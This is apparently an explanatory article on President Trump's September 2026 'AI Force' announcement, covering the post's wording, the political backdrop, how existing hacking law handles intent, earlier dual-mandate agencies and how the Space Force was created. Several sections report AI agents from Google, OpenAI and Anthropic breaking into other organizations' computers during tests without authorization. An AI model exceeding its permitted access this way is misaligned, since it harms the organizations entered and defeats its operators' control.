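# Trump's "AI Force" proposal of September 2026: its mission, its reception and what came of it

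## What did Trump announce on 19 September 2026, and why then?

On Saturday 19 September 2026, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social, the social network his media company runs, that he was forming a US government body called the AI Force. He wrote that the government would help the artificial intelligence (AI) industry grow and also look for "BAD", and that he would soon name an AI "Czar". He compared the new body to the Space Force, the military branch that dates from his first term. On 29 September, he signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and technology companies signed a separate accord at the White House the same day. On 4 October, the government announced a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

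A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms humans at practically everything, but the Axios report *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force" modeled on Space Force* (Pantazi, 2026) defined it as AI that is more capable than people and can also escape their control. An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct the use of powers and money that the Constitution or Congress already provides, but it cannot create new powers or funding.

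"AI czar" is an informal title for the White House staff member who coordinates federal AI policy for the president. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The White House will not say what Trump's AI Force is* that the job requires no Senate confirmation and carries no statutory powers. The Director of National Intelligence, by contrast, holds an office that Congress created by law. The Senate confirms the director, who oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies.

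### The text of the post

The post is four paragraphs long. Sundance (2026) reproduced it in full on a partisan conservative blog, in *President Trump Announces AI Task Force and Pending Appointment of AI Czar*, and the wording matches the passages quoted in ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) and in Pantazi's report.

The post opens with a list of "Hoaxes" that Trump blames on "the Radical Left Dumocrats". The list starts with Russia and Ukraine, continues with global warming, his two impeachments and two entries about transgender people, and ends with "the decimation, or destruction, of AI". Read literally, this calls the destruction of AI a hoax, which is confusing because Trump then vows not to let it happen. Newsrooms took him to mean that the fear of AI is the hoax. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, for instance, described him as dismissing worries about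 a superintelligence that could threaten human existence. His earlier posts support that reading. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and likened them to several of the same episodes.

The second paragraph of the post is about data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Trump argued that opponents attacked data centers first, failed once communities saw the benefits, and then moved on to AI itself. He compared this to replacing "Global Warming" with "Climate Change", which he considers a broader term. Communities with data centers, he wrote, got "Higher Salaries, Lower Taxes, and Safer Streets", but he named no community and gave no figures. The day before the post, Stanciuc reported, the House of Representatives had passed a bill on data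 center grid costs by 417 votes to 3, which casts some doubt on his claim that the campaign against data centers had "largely failed".

Trump then promised that the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and would instead "cherish it, help it, and watch over it". But he added that the government "will also be looking for BAD", which he said it could do "very easily" with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". He did not define BAD, which could cover crimes that people commit with AI, misconduct by AI companies, or the behavior of the systems themselves. Some reports, including Earle (2026), in *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'*, shortened the phrase to the criminal justice system. Omitting "Civil" matters a little, because civil law allows lawsuits and penalties where nobody has committed a crime. Trump was relying on laws already in force,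 and ABC News read the passage as a rejection of new regulation.

The AI Force appears only in the last paragraph. Trump wrote that he was forming it "for this purpose", "much like I did Space Force", which he called a "tremendous SUCCESS". The main ambiguity in the announcement is which purpose he meant. The phrase comes right after the sentences about BAD, so the most natural reading is that the AI Force would look for it. ABC News and Earle both read it that way. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* put help for the industry first and the search for BAD second. *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force*, a Gizmodo article (Yildirim, 2026), gave the motive as Trump's irritation with people who attack the industry. The post supports each of these readings to some degree, because the promises to help and to watch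 appear together just before "for this purpose".

Trump gave the czar a single sentence, writing that "To that end" he would announce the appointment "in the near future" and that "Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!" The Jerusalem Post and Yildirim both reported that the czar would lead the AI Force, which is a reasonable guess, but Trump did not write it. The remark about intelligence echoed his description of himself earlier that week, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

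At the end of the post, Trump called AI the next Industrial Revolution or internet, only larger, and said it would eventually account for "possibly as much as 25%" of US gross domestic product. He gave no source or date for that figure. He added that the United States was leading China and that he intended to keep it that way.

The Jerusalem Post reported that on the same Saturday Trump called the term "artificial intelligence" inadequate and suggested Superior, Extreme or Supreme Intelligence instead. He also polled his Truth Social followers on the name. The order of 29 September used another name, "Super Intelligence".

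### What the post left out

Trump did not say which agency would house the AI Force or who would lead it. He gave no budget, start date or legal basis for it. He also did not say whether its staff would be soldiers, prosecutors, scientists or White House aides, or whether it would deal specifically with frontier models or with all kinds of AI.

It was also unclear whether the AI Force would be military or civilian. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump to Form 'AI Force'* (2026), called the body "unspecified" and reported that the White House had not immediately answered a question on the point. Trump's post compared it to the Space Force, which suggests a military service, though Congress created that branch by law and, as ABC News noted, would have to act again to add another. The post also referred to the justice system, which suggests civilian law enforcement,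 and that would not require a new branch.

Two days later, Stanciuc still found no bill, executive order, budget or agency designation behind the announcement, most likely because nobody had prepared one. Unnamed sources told Axios that the post had surprised Trump's own advisers (Curi, 2026, *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble*). They expected the czar to be a practiced spokesperson with Silicon Valley ties who could lead a "rebranding" of AI, a publicity job that has little to do with looking for BAD. But the sources were describing their expectations after the event, and an account from surprised advisers is weak evidence of what Trump himself had in mind.

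### The weeks before the post

Trump was answering an argument that had begun inside the AI industry. According to The Jerusalem Post, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic early in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly and set out three steps for doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed with him, and Pantazi counted Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, among those who wanted a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Yildirim noted that some critics saw the warnings as a bid for favorable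 rules from Washington, or as alarmism that would stifle innovation.

Trump rejected the warnings almost at once. In Ireland on 13 September he called those who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day, in a series of posts, he named himself the "Hoax Buster" and described the alarm as part of a "sick conspiracy", as Basu (2026) reported for Axios in *"I am the Hoax Buster"*. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The question was fair, and critics who suspected self-interest had an answer, but Trump used it to argue that the danger was invented. That day he also telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Compton (2026), in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*, described the call as a surprise. Over the speakerphone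 Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

Much of the 19 September post repeated what Trump had been writing all week, but the AI Force and the czar were new. ABC News noted that the post's reliance on existing law resembled remarks by David Sacks, the former AI czar, who had told a Politico conference on 16 September that any talk of regulating AI should start from the regulations already on the books.

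Meanwhile, news outlets were reporting cases of AI systems doing things that nobody had authorized. The best documented case involves Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In May, the security firm Irregular was testing Gemini models as agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The models reached the open internet by mistake and broke into the systems of three companies. The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026) reported that the model used public information and guessed login credentials. Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and decided that it did not need to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Both articles cited here are dated the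 same day as Trump's post.

People can disagree about how alarming the episode was. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed it to human error, because someone had apparently misconfigured the test, and added that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered. A misconfigured test is different from a model trying to escape, but Gemini still broke into real companies once the barrier was missing. Kerns also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar disclosures over the summer.

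A second story that month involved the armed forces. Yildirim mentioned reports that AI "hallucinations", false statements that a system presents as fact, had led to near-catastrophic decisions in the US military. TMZ's *Trump Says He Will Create A.I. Force and Pick Artificial Intelligence Czar* (2026) went further, reporting that a faulty AI-generated intelligence report had almost started a war with China. Both were relaying other reports, and the tabloid's version deserves particular caution. These reported incidents make it easier to see why a president who called the danger a hoax would still add a line about looking for "BAD", but he mentioned none of them in his post, so any link to the AI Force is an inference.

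The dispute over data centers was older and affected voters more directly. On 31 August, nine weeks before the midterm elections for Congress, Trump wrote that communities could only refuse data centers because they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He called the industry the "Golden Goose". Fortune (2026) reported that he promised lower taxes and plentiful jobs to towns that accepted data centers and warned that China "could not be happier" when others refused. According to Axios' *"Let data reign"* (2026), the post frustrated and confused some of his supporters, and Republicans had been trying to get away from the subject. NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards and Poor'* noted that the popularity of data centers had fallen steeply.

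By mid-September, with an election approaching, Trump was defending an unpopular building program and dismissing a fear that the industry's leaders had voiced, and his opponents were pressing the issue. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Pantazi also reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sent out a campaign email the evening before Trump's post, calling for strict safety standards and public oversight of AI. Stanciuc quoted Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as saying that the president "feels pressure to say something". This explanation fits the evidence better than the others offered because it accounts for the haste, the missing details and the partisan opening of the post, but it remains an outsider's inference about Trump's motives.

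Two other factors may have played a part. The czar's job had been vacant since March, when Sacks reached the 130-day yearly limit for his type of appointment, and the White House had not planned to replace him. Trump's promise of a new czar reversed that decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also due to meet the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, on 20 September, the day after the post, and they were expected to discuss tariffs and AI. Bessent said the talks would cover both closed-weight models and open-weight ones, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Trump's closing boast about leading China would have suited the eve of such a meeting. Earle reported the post and the meeting together but did not claim that one prompted the other.

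### Main dates, 19 September to 3 November 2026

- **19 September:** Trump writes on Truth Social that he is forming the AI Force and will soon name an AI czar.
- **20 September:** Scheduled date of the talks between Bessent and Li Qiang, with AI on the expected agenda.
- **21 September:** Stanciuc reports that the White House has still not explained what the AI Force is; Curi reports that officials and executives are competing for the czar's job.
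- **29 September:** Trump signs the Super Intelligence order. Technology companies sign the separate Super Intelligence accord at the White House.
- **4 October:** The government announces the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton as its leader.
- **3 November:** Americans vote in the midterm elections.

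## How could one body both promote AI and look for "BAD"?

Governments routinely promote and police industries, usually through separate offices. In Washington, the Commerce Department promotes American business and the Justice Department prosecutes companies that break the law. A public body that must do both for an industry has a dual mandate, and its two duties can conflict.

Whether the two jobs would have conflicted in the AI Force depends mostly on what Trump meant by "BAD". If he meant fraudsters and hackers who use AI, there is little conflict, since AI companies have no interest in protecting them. If he also meant misconduct by the companies, the AI Force's staff would have had to investigate the firms whose growth they were supposed to secure. Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, saw a hint of a law enforcement role in the post. Curi put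 more weight on promotion, writing that Trump wanted to shift the AI safety debate toward economics and cast people who favor a slowdown as "doomers".

### What existing law can do

Trump proposed to rely on the existing justice system. Under criminal law, investigators collect evidence after someone does something harmful or tries to, and a prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges. A company would need no license to build a model, no test result to release it and no official's approval at any stage. Drug makers, by contrast, must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it.

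Criminal law can prevent some harm, because the threat of prison deters people and an attempt or conspiracy can be a crime even if it fails. In civil cases, a judge can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, before the harm is complete. But a prosecutor or plaintiff must first bring evidence against a particular defendant, and no official examines a model merely because it is powerful.

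Sacks had a broader idea of existing law than Trump, who mentioned only the justice system. ABC News reported that Sacks also counted the rules that administrative agencies issue. These agencies can often set rules and inspect companies before anything goes wrong.

He had already told prosecutors to concentrate on crimes that involve AI. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns cyber defense and voluntary model testing, but Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of federal criminal law against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during such a break-in to further another crime. It names three statutes:

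- **18 U.S.C. 1028**, on identity fraud.
- **18 U.S.C. 1030**, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main federal law against hacking.
- **18 U.S.C. 1343**, on wire fraud, meaning fraud by telephone, internet or other electronic communication.

Section 4 also covers people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal use. It directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases but creates no new crime or heavier penalty. The order's section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Trump had therefore chosen to help AI developers, avoid licensing and prosecute people who misuse AI more than three months before his September post, which added the idea of a dedicated body.

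### Proving intent when an agent acts without instruction

These laws work reasonably well against a person who uses AI to run a scam or break into a bank's network, because that person has a criminal purpose. They fit the summer's incidents much less well, because AI agents entered other organizations' computers and there is no public evidence that any human had asked them to. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explained that an agent can exceed its authority without malicious intent, by pursuing a legitimate goal through methods that nobody approved.

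Offenses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 depend on what the defendant meant to do. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr, lists the main ones: intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code to intentionally cause damage. Justice Department guidance also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, took this to mean that an accidental intrusion is not enough.

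Prosecutors cannot charge the agent because it is not a legal person, so they would have to charge the company or someone who works there. American courts can convict a corporation of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. They attribute the employee's intent to the company. No court has recognized software as having an intent that could be attributed in the same way.

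Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out how odd this is at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports about OpenAI's agents in July and August would produce something close to an indictment with a confession in it. His comparison also shows why a prosecution would be difficult, since there is no such employee to charge. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act, as it now stands, for a charge over these hacks. Kiran Raj, another former department official, made much the same point in Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, calling it "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies had intended the break-ins.

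One provision of the Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Cohen and colleagues argued that a company might fall under this provision if it deliberately disabled a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the provision may not get around the problem.

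The precedents that Cohen and colleagues offered don't fully resolve this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But he had written the program to enter other people's computers and had released it on purpose. In a 2021 civil case, a federal court in Georgia found that car owners had adequately alleged intent against Porsche, which had deliberately sent a remote software update that did unintended damage. The AI companies, however, describe their agents' break-ins as testing accidents, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case.

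The companies' defense may get weaker with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly claim it didn't know its agents might do this.

Kajunju acknowledged that applying the Act to AI agents could be complicated. The argument is also better suited to proving carelessness than intent, because someone can know that agents sometimes break into computers without intending for one to do so.

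In the week of Trump's post, the FBI director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude all of the companies' accidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone "associated with AI" who broke criminal law, but had no plans to regulate the technology. Tucker reported that, as of 24 September, the FBI had not announced any investigation of the hacks.

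Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, then introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a test of negligence, which is much easier to prove than intent. There would be little need for such a change if existing law dealt with these cases "very easily", as Trump wrote.

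Civil law is more promising, because many civil claims require no proof of intent. Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could apply, as could state tort law, which lets people sue over harm others have caused them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he also wanted strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

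State officials have since taken this route, which did not require an AI Force. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the Delaware Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit on 16 November accusing the company of obstructing state investigations and lacking proper safeguards. The announcement came about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

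### An example: company A's agent enters company B's computers

Suppose company A gives an AI agent a legitimate task. While working on it, the agent enters company B's computers without B's permission and without anyone at A telling it to. A promoter, a prosecutor and a regulator would each have different things to do, at different times.

| | Before A starts the agent | While the agent is in B's computers | After A or B discovers the entry |
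|---|---|---|---|
| **Promoter** | Helps A find customers, sites and electricity | Does nothing | Reassures investors and argues against hasty new rules |
| **Prosecutor** | Does nothing, unless there is evidence that someone at A is planning a crime | Probably does not know | Obtains A's records, asks what its staff knew and intended, and decides whether to bring charges |
| **Regulator** | Sets safety standards, checks A's precautions and can delay the launch | Can order A to stop the agent, if A reports the problem in time | Finds the cause and requires A and similar companies to fix it |

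The regulator in this example is hypothetical. In July, House members proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), but Trump's post proposed no such power.

A prosecutor would start late, because somebody must first discover the break-in and report it. About four months passed between the Gemini break-ins and Google's public confirmation of them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). When Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two had not noticed. The Hugging Face intrusion involved some 17,000 actions in under two days, so even a regulator with the power to stop an agent might have been too slow.

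A regulator's main advantage would therefore come before launch, but that advantage has limits. Several of the summer's incidents happened during tests of what the models could do, which a regulator might well require. A rule that required such tests without setting standards for isolating them could have led to more such accidents.

An AI Force with both of Trump's aims would have promoted AI and done at least some of a prosecutor's work. Those aims would have conflicted right after the discovery, when the staff promoting AI would want to calm the public and the investigators would want A's internal records. The AI Force probably could not have brought charges itself, since the Justice Department normally does that, but its staff could have decided which cases to refer to the department.

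### The arguments for and against the combination

Supporters of Trump's approach can argue that existing law punishes wrongdoers without slowing everyone else. A licensing system imposes costs and delays on every developer, including the great majority whose products harm nobody. Officials would also have to judge in advance which models are dangerous, which is hard even for the people who build them, while courts can wait for the facts. Ohm, who wants stricter liability than Trump does, praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Republican senators at the same hearing worried about China, and Joni Ernst of Iowa told her colleagues that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind.

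Some evidence also suggests that the threat of liability affects companies before any harm occurs. Cohen and colleagues advised companies to record every decision about a model's guardrails before making it, along with the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. A company that writes all this down may well notice a bad decision in time. But the lawyers recommended the record as a defense in court, and it could serve that purpose without making the agent safer.

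A body that knew the industry well might spot wrongdoing sooner, and companies might talk more freely to officials who wanted them to succeed. These are the best reasons for giving both jobs to one body rather than leaving enforcement to the Justice Department.

But punishment cannot undo some harms. Hawley's examples at the hearing were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. A court can order compensation for the bank's customers, but not for a patient who has died. A small company might be unable to pay for the damage it caused, and the disasters that Coxon and Hubinger feared might leave nobody to sue.

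A promoter also has reasons to overlook harm. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department would have to use its discretion about whether to make an example of a company that tested its agents recklessly. Prosecutors seldom have to explain publicly why they did not bring a case, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a promoter had influenced the decision. AI Force officials who uncovered serious wrongdoing at a leading company would also have contradicted the "Hoax Buster" who appointed them.

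The administration could use the same discretion to punish companies it dislikes. Ma noted that the Defense Department had earlier tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which a judge ruled illegal. Existing law can even discourage caution. The day before Trump's post, customers sued several AI companies under antitrust law, claiming that the companies' agreement to slow development would make AI subscriptions less valuable.

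On balance, the argument for relying on existing law is convincing where money can repair the harm and someone can trace it to a human decision. It is much weaker for irreversible harms and agents that act without instruction. Even where it is convincing, it is an argument against licensing and gives little reason to let AI's promoters choose which cases to investigate.

### Two earlier dual mandates

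The United States has asked one agency to both promote and regulate a technology before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and, in 1954, opened nuclear power to private companies. The commission then had to encourage the new industry while licensing its reactors and keeping them safe. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of putting the industry's growth ahead of safety, and at hearings that began in 1972, some experts from its own laboratories questioned whether its rules for emergency reactor cooling were adequate. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development work to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

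The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar pair of duties from 1958, when Congress told it to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Federal officials at first defended the airline as safe, but grounded it the following month after inspections found serious problems. Later that year, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the FAA's mandate.

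The FAA's history also gives reason to doubt that companies confide in a friendly enforcer. In the 1970s the agency wanted pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but many feared it would use the reports to punish them. NASA, which had no power to penalize pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the system.

No commentator seems to have compared the AI Force with the Atomic Energy Commission or the FAA. Coverage by ABC News, Axios and Fortune mentioned only the Space Force, which was Trump's own comparison. The two older agencies are more useful for judging the AI Force's two aims, though they had stronger powers. The commission could refuse to license a reactor and the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, so the worry was that they would use those powers too gently. The AI Force, as Trump described it, would have had the same conflict of interest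 but no comparable power to stop a product in advance.

Separating the duties does not guarantee strict oversight, either. More than two decades after Congress changed the FAA's mandate, two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee concluded that the agency had left too much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government because employees had misled the FAA about the aircraft's flight-control software, a charge it could not have brought if Boeing had had no regulator.

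## Could the AI Force have been a military branch like the Space Force?

Only Congress could have made the AI Force a military branch. A president can order the Pentagon to plan a new branch with its own personnel, budget and doctrine, as Trump did for the Space Force in June 2018. But the Space Force did not exist until Congress passed a law creating it, which Trump signed 18 months later. He could have tried the same route with the AI Force, but it would have been slow, and a military branch would have been an odd choice for helping an industry and looking for "BAD".

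### How the Space Force came about

People in Washington had argued about a separate space service for years before Trump took up the idea. A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld discussed one in 2001. In 2017 the House of Representatives put a "Space Corps" into its version of the annual defense bill. Trump's defense secretary, James Mattis, objected because he thought it would add overhead and encourage a narrow view of space operations. Negotiators took the Space Corps out of the final bill and asked the Pentagon for a study instead.

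Trump gave his order on 18 June 2018, at a meeting of the National Space Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president on space policy. He told the Defense Department to start establishing a sixth branch of the armed forces, "separate but equal" to the Air Force, and asked General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to carry this out. Space.com's *Trump: 'We Are Going to Have the Space Force'* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had planned the remarks weeks earlier, though they sounded improvised, and that Pentagon officials knew about them in advance. His advisers had no such warning about the AI Force, if Curi's sources are right.

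The Pentagon delivered its study that August. A White House fact sheet lists five steps that the study said the department could take immediately, and creating the service itself was not among them. The steps included a Space Development Agency to field new technology and a United States Space Command to plan and improve space warfighting.

On 19 February 2019 Trump signed Space Policy Directive 4, the White House's *Establishment of the United States Space Force*. The directive told the defense secretary to draft a bill but did not itself create the service. That would require Congress to act, as the specialist site SpacePolicyOnline noted above its copy, *Text of Space Policy Directive-4 (SPD-4)*. The directive placed the proposed branch inside the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps sits inside the Department of the Navy. It excluded NASA, the weather and ocean agency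 NOAA, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites.

Congress agreed that December, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The act passed 377 to 48 in the House, which Democrats controlled by then, and 86 to 8 in the Senate. It also gave federal employees 12 weeks of paid parental leave, which Democrats wanted, and news reports at the time described the leave as a trade for the Space Force.

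Trump signed the act on 20 December 2019, and the Space Force was established that evening, mostly through a change of name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), the act redesignated Air Force Space Command, in Colorado, as the Space Force. About 16,000 military and civilian staff came with it. SpaceNews noted that Congress had not authorized any new hires.

Even the figure of 16,000 overstates how quickly the Space Force acquired its own people, because those assigned to it had not transferred into it. About 3,400 officers and 6,200 enlisted members could choose to join, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Established as Trump Signs NDAA*. At first its only formal member was its chief, General John Raymond. The Air Force also continued to supply about three-quarters of what the Congressional Research Service calls "enabling functions",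 such as logistics, computer support and running bases.

The Space Force received little money in its first year. Congress approves military programs and recommends amounts in an authorization act, then provides the cash in a separate appropriations act. The authorizers supported the administration's request for $72.4 million to set up the Space Force, but SpaceNews and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fiscal 2020 Appropriations Bill Heads to Trump’s Desk* reported that the appropriators gave it $40 million. Barbara Barrett, the Air Force secretary, said she could manage with less because a quarter of the fiscal year had already passed. These sums covered only the start-up work, and funding for the satellites and most salaries stayed in Air Force accounts.

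The Space Force's first budget as a separate branch came a year later. Hoffman (2020), in *$696M Defense Appropriations Bill Includes Separate Funding Accounts for Space Force*, put it at $15.2 billion for fiscal year 2021, most of it for programs the Air Force had previously paid for. The Space Force requested 9,979 people for that year, 6,434 of them military (Congressional Research Service, 2021). By January 2026 it had about 10,000 military members and 5,000 civilians. General Shawn Bratton, its second-in-command, still called it "tiny" and said that single organizations in the Army and Air Force were bigger (Breaking Defense, 2026).

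As a rough guide, at the Space Force's pace, a law creating the AI Force would have come in March 2028 and its first full budget in March 2029, two months after Trump's term ends. The AI Force would probably have taken longer, since the Space Force started with a Pentagon study under way, a command ready to be renamed and a House that had already voted for something similar.

### The forms an AI Force could have taken

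At the Pentagon briefing on the day Trump signed the law creating the Space Force, reporters kept confusing the new service branch with Space Command, a combatant command. In the Department of Defense's *Space Force Briefing Transcript*, Raymond traces the distinction to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Service branches recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. Combatant commands, such as Central Command or Cyber Command, direct the forces that the branches supply, so an Army soldier may fight under Central Command.

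Under existing law, a president can create a combatant command through the defense secretary. Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in December 2018, and it opened in August 2019, four months before the Space Force. He could have created an AI Command the same way, but it would have needed forces to direct. Space Command could call on units that already operated satellites and tracked missiles, while few military units exist solely to run AI.

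The defense secretary can also set up a defense agency to do work that several branches need. The Space Development Agency opened in March 2019, about seven months after the Pentagon's study proposed it. An office inside the department can start even faster. The deputy defense secretary established the Pentagon's first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, by memorandum in June 2018, nine days after Trump's Space Force order.

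In his newsletter, the journalist Ken Klippenstein considered a new branch, a new command and a powerful agency like the National Security Agency (NSA) as possible forms for the AI Force (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*). President Truman created the NSA in 1952 with a secret memorandum, without an act of Congress, and it grew into one of the largest intelligence agencies in the world. A defense agency can therefore become powerful without a founding law, as long as Congress keeps funding it.

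Outside the military, creating a new independent agency or department requires a law. Presidents could once create agencies by submitting a reorganization plan that took effect unless Congress objected. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency and the Drug Enforcement Administration this way, but Congress let the power lapse in 1984. George W. Bush therefore had to ask Congress for a Department of Homeland Security. He proposed it in June 2002 and signed the law that November, and most of its component agencies were transferred to it the following March. Few proposals for new agencies are as urgent as that one was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

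Bush had started with a much smaller body, the White House Office of Homeland Security, which he announced nine days after the attacks and created by executive order on 8 October 2001. Its director, Tom Ridge, had influence with the president but no authority over the budgets or staff of the agencies he was supposed to coordinate. This weakness became one of the main arguments for a full department.

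A task force, the lightest form, brings together officials from existing agencies, who keep their own powers and usually their own salaries. In July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, President George W. Bush announced a Corporate Fraud Task Force of prosecutors and regulators and signed the order creating it the same day. It could bring cases at once because its members already had the power to do so.

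| Form | Who can create it | Speed in an earlier case | Money | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Service branch** | Congress | Space Force: 18 months from order to law | Its own budget from Congress | Recruits, trains and equips forces |
| **Combatant command** | The president, through the defense secretary | Space Command: 8 months from order to opening | Existing defense budgets, then its own requests | Directs military operations |
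| **Defense agency** | The defense secretary, or Congress | Space Development Agency: 7 months from proposal to opening | Defense funds that Congress approves | Buys equipment or provides services for several branches |
| **Independent civilian agency or department** | Congress | Homeland Security: 5 months from proposal to law, 9 to opening | Its own budget from Congress | Whatever the law grants, which can include licensing and inspection |
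| **White House office** | The president | Office of Homeland Security: under 3 weeks from announcement to order | White House funds and borrowed staff | Advises and coordinates |
| **Task force** | The president or a department head | Corporate Fraud Task Force: the same day | Mostly its members' existing budgets | The powers its members already have |

Trump could therefore have had a task force that included prosecutors working within days, and the Super Intelligence Force of 4 October is this kind of body. Whatever form the AI Force took, only Congress could give it new powers over companies or a large budget of its own.

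A military branch would also have been poorly suited to looking for "BAD" through the criminal justice system. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it. Congress added the Space Force to the act's list of branches in 2021 and would presumably have done the same with an AI service. Its members could have lent the FBI equipment or given it technical advice, but they could not ordinarily have searched a company's offices or arrested its staff.

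Congress can write a different rule, as it did for the Coast Guard, an armed service that belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime. Its members inspect ships for safety, rescue sailors and make arrests at sea. An AI Force with a similar mix of duties would have matched Trump's post better than a copy of the Space Force, but it would have needed the inspection powers that he was trying to avoid giving anyone.

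### What defense specialists made of it

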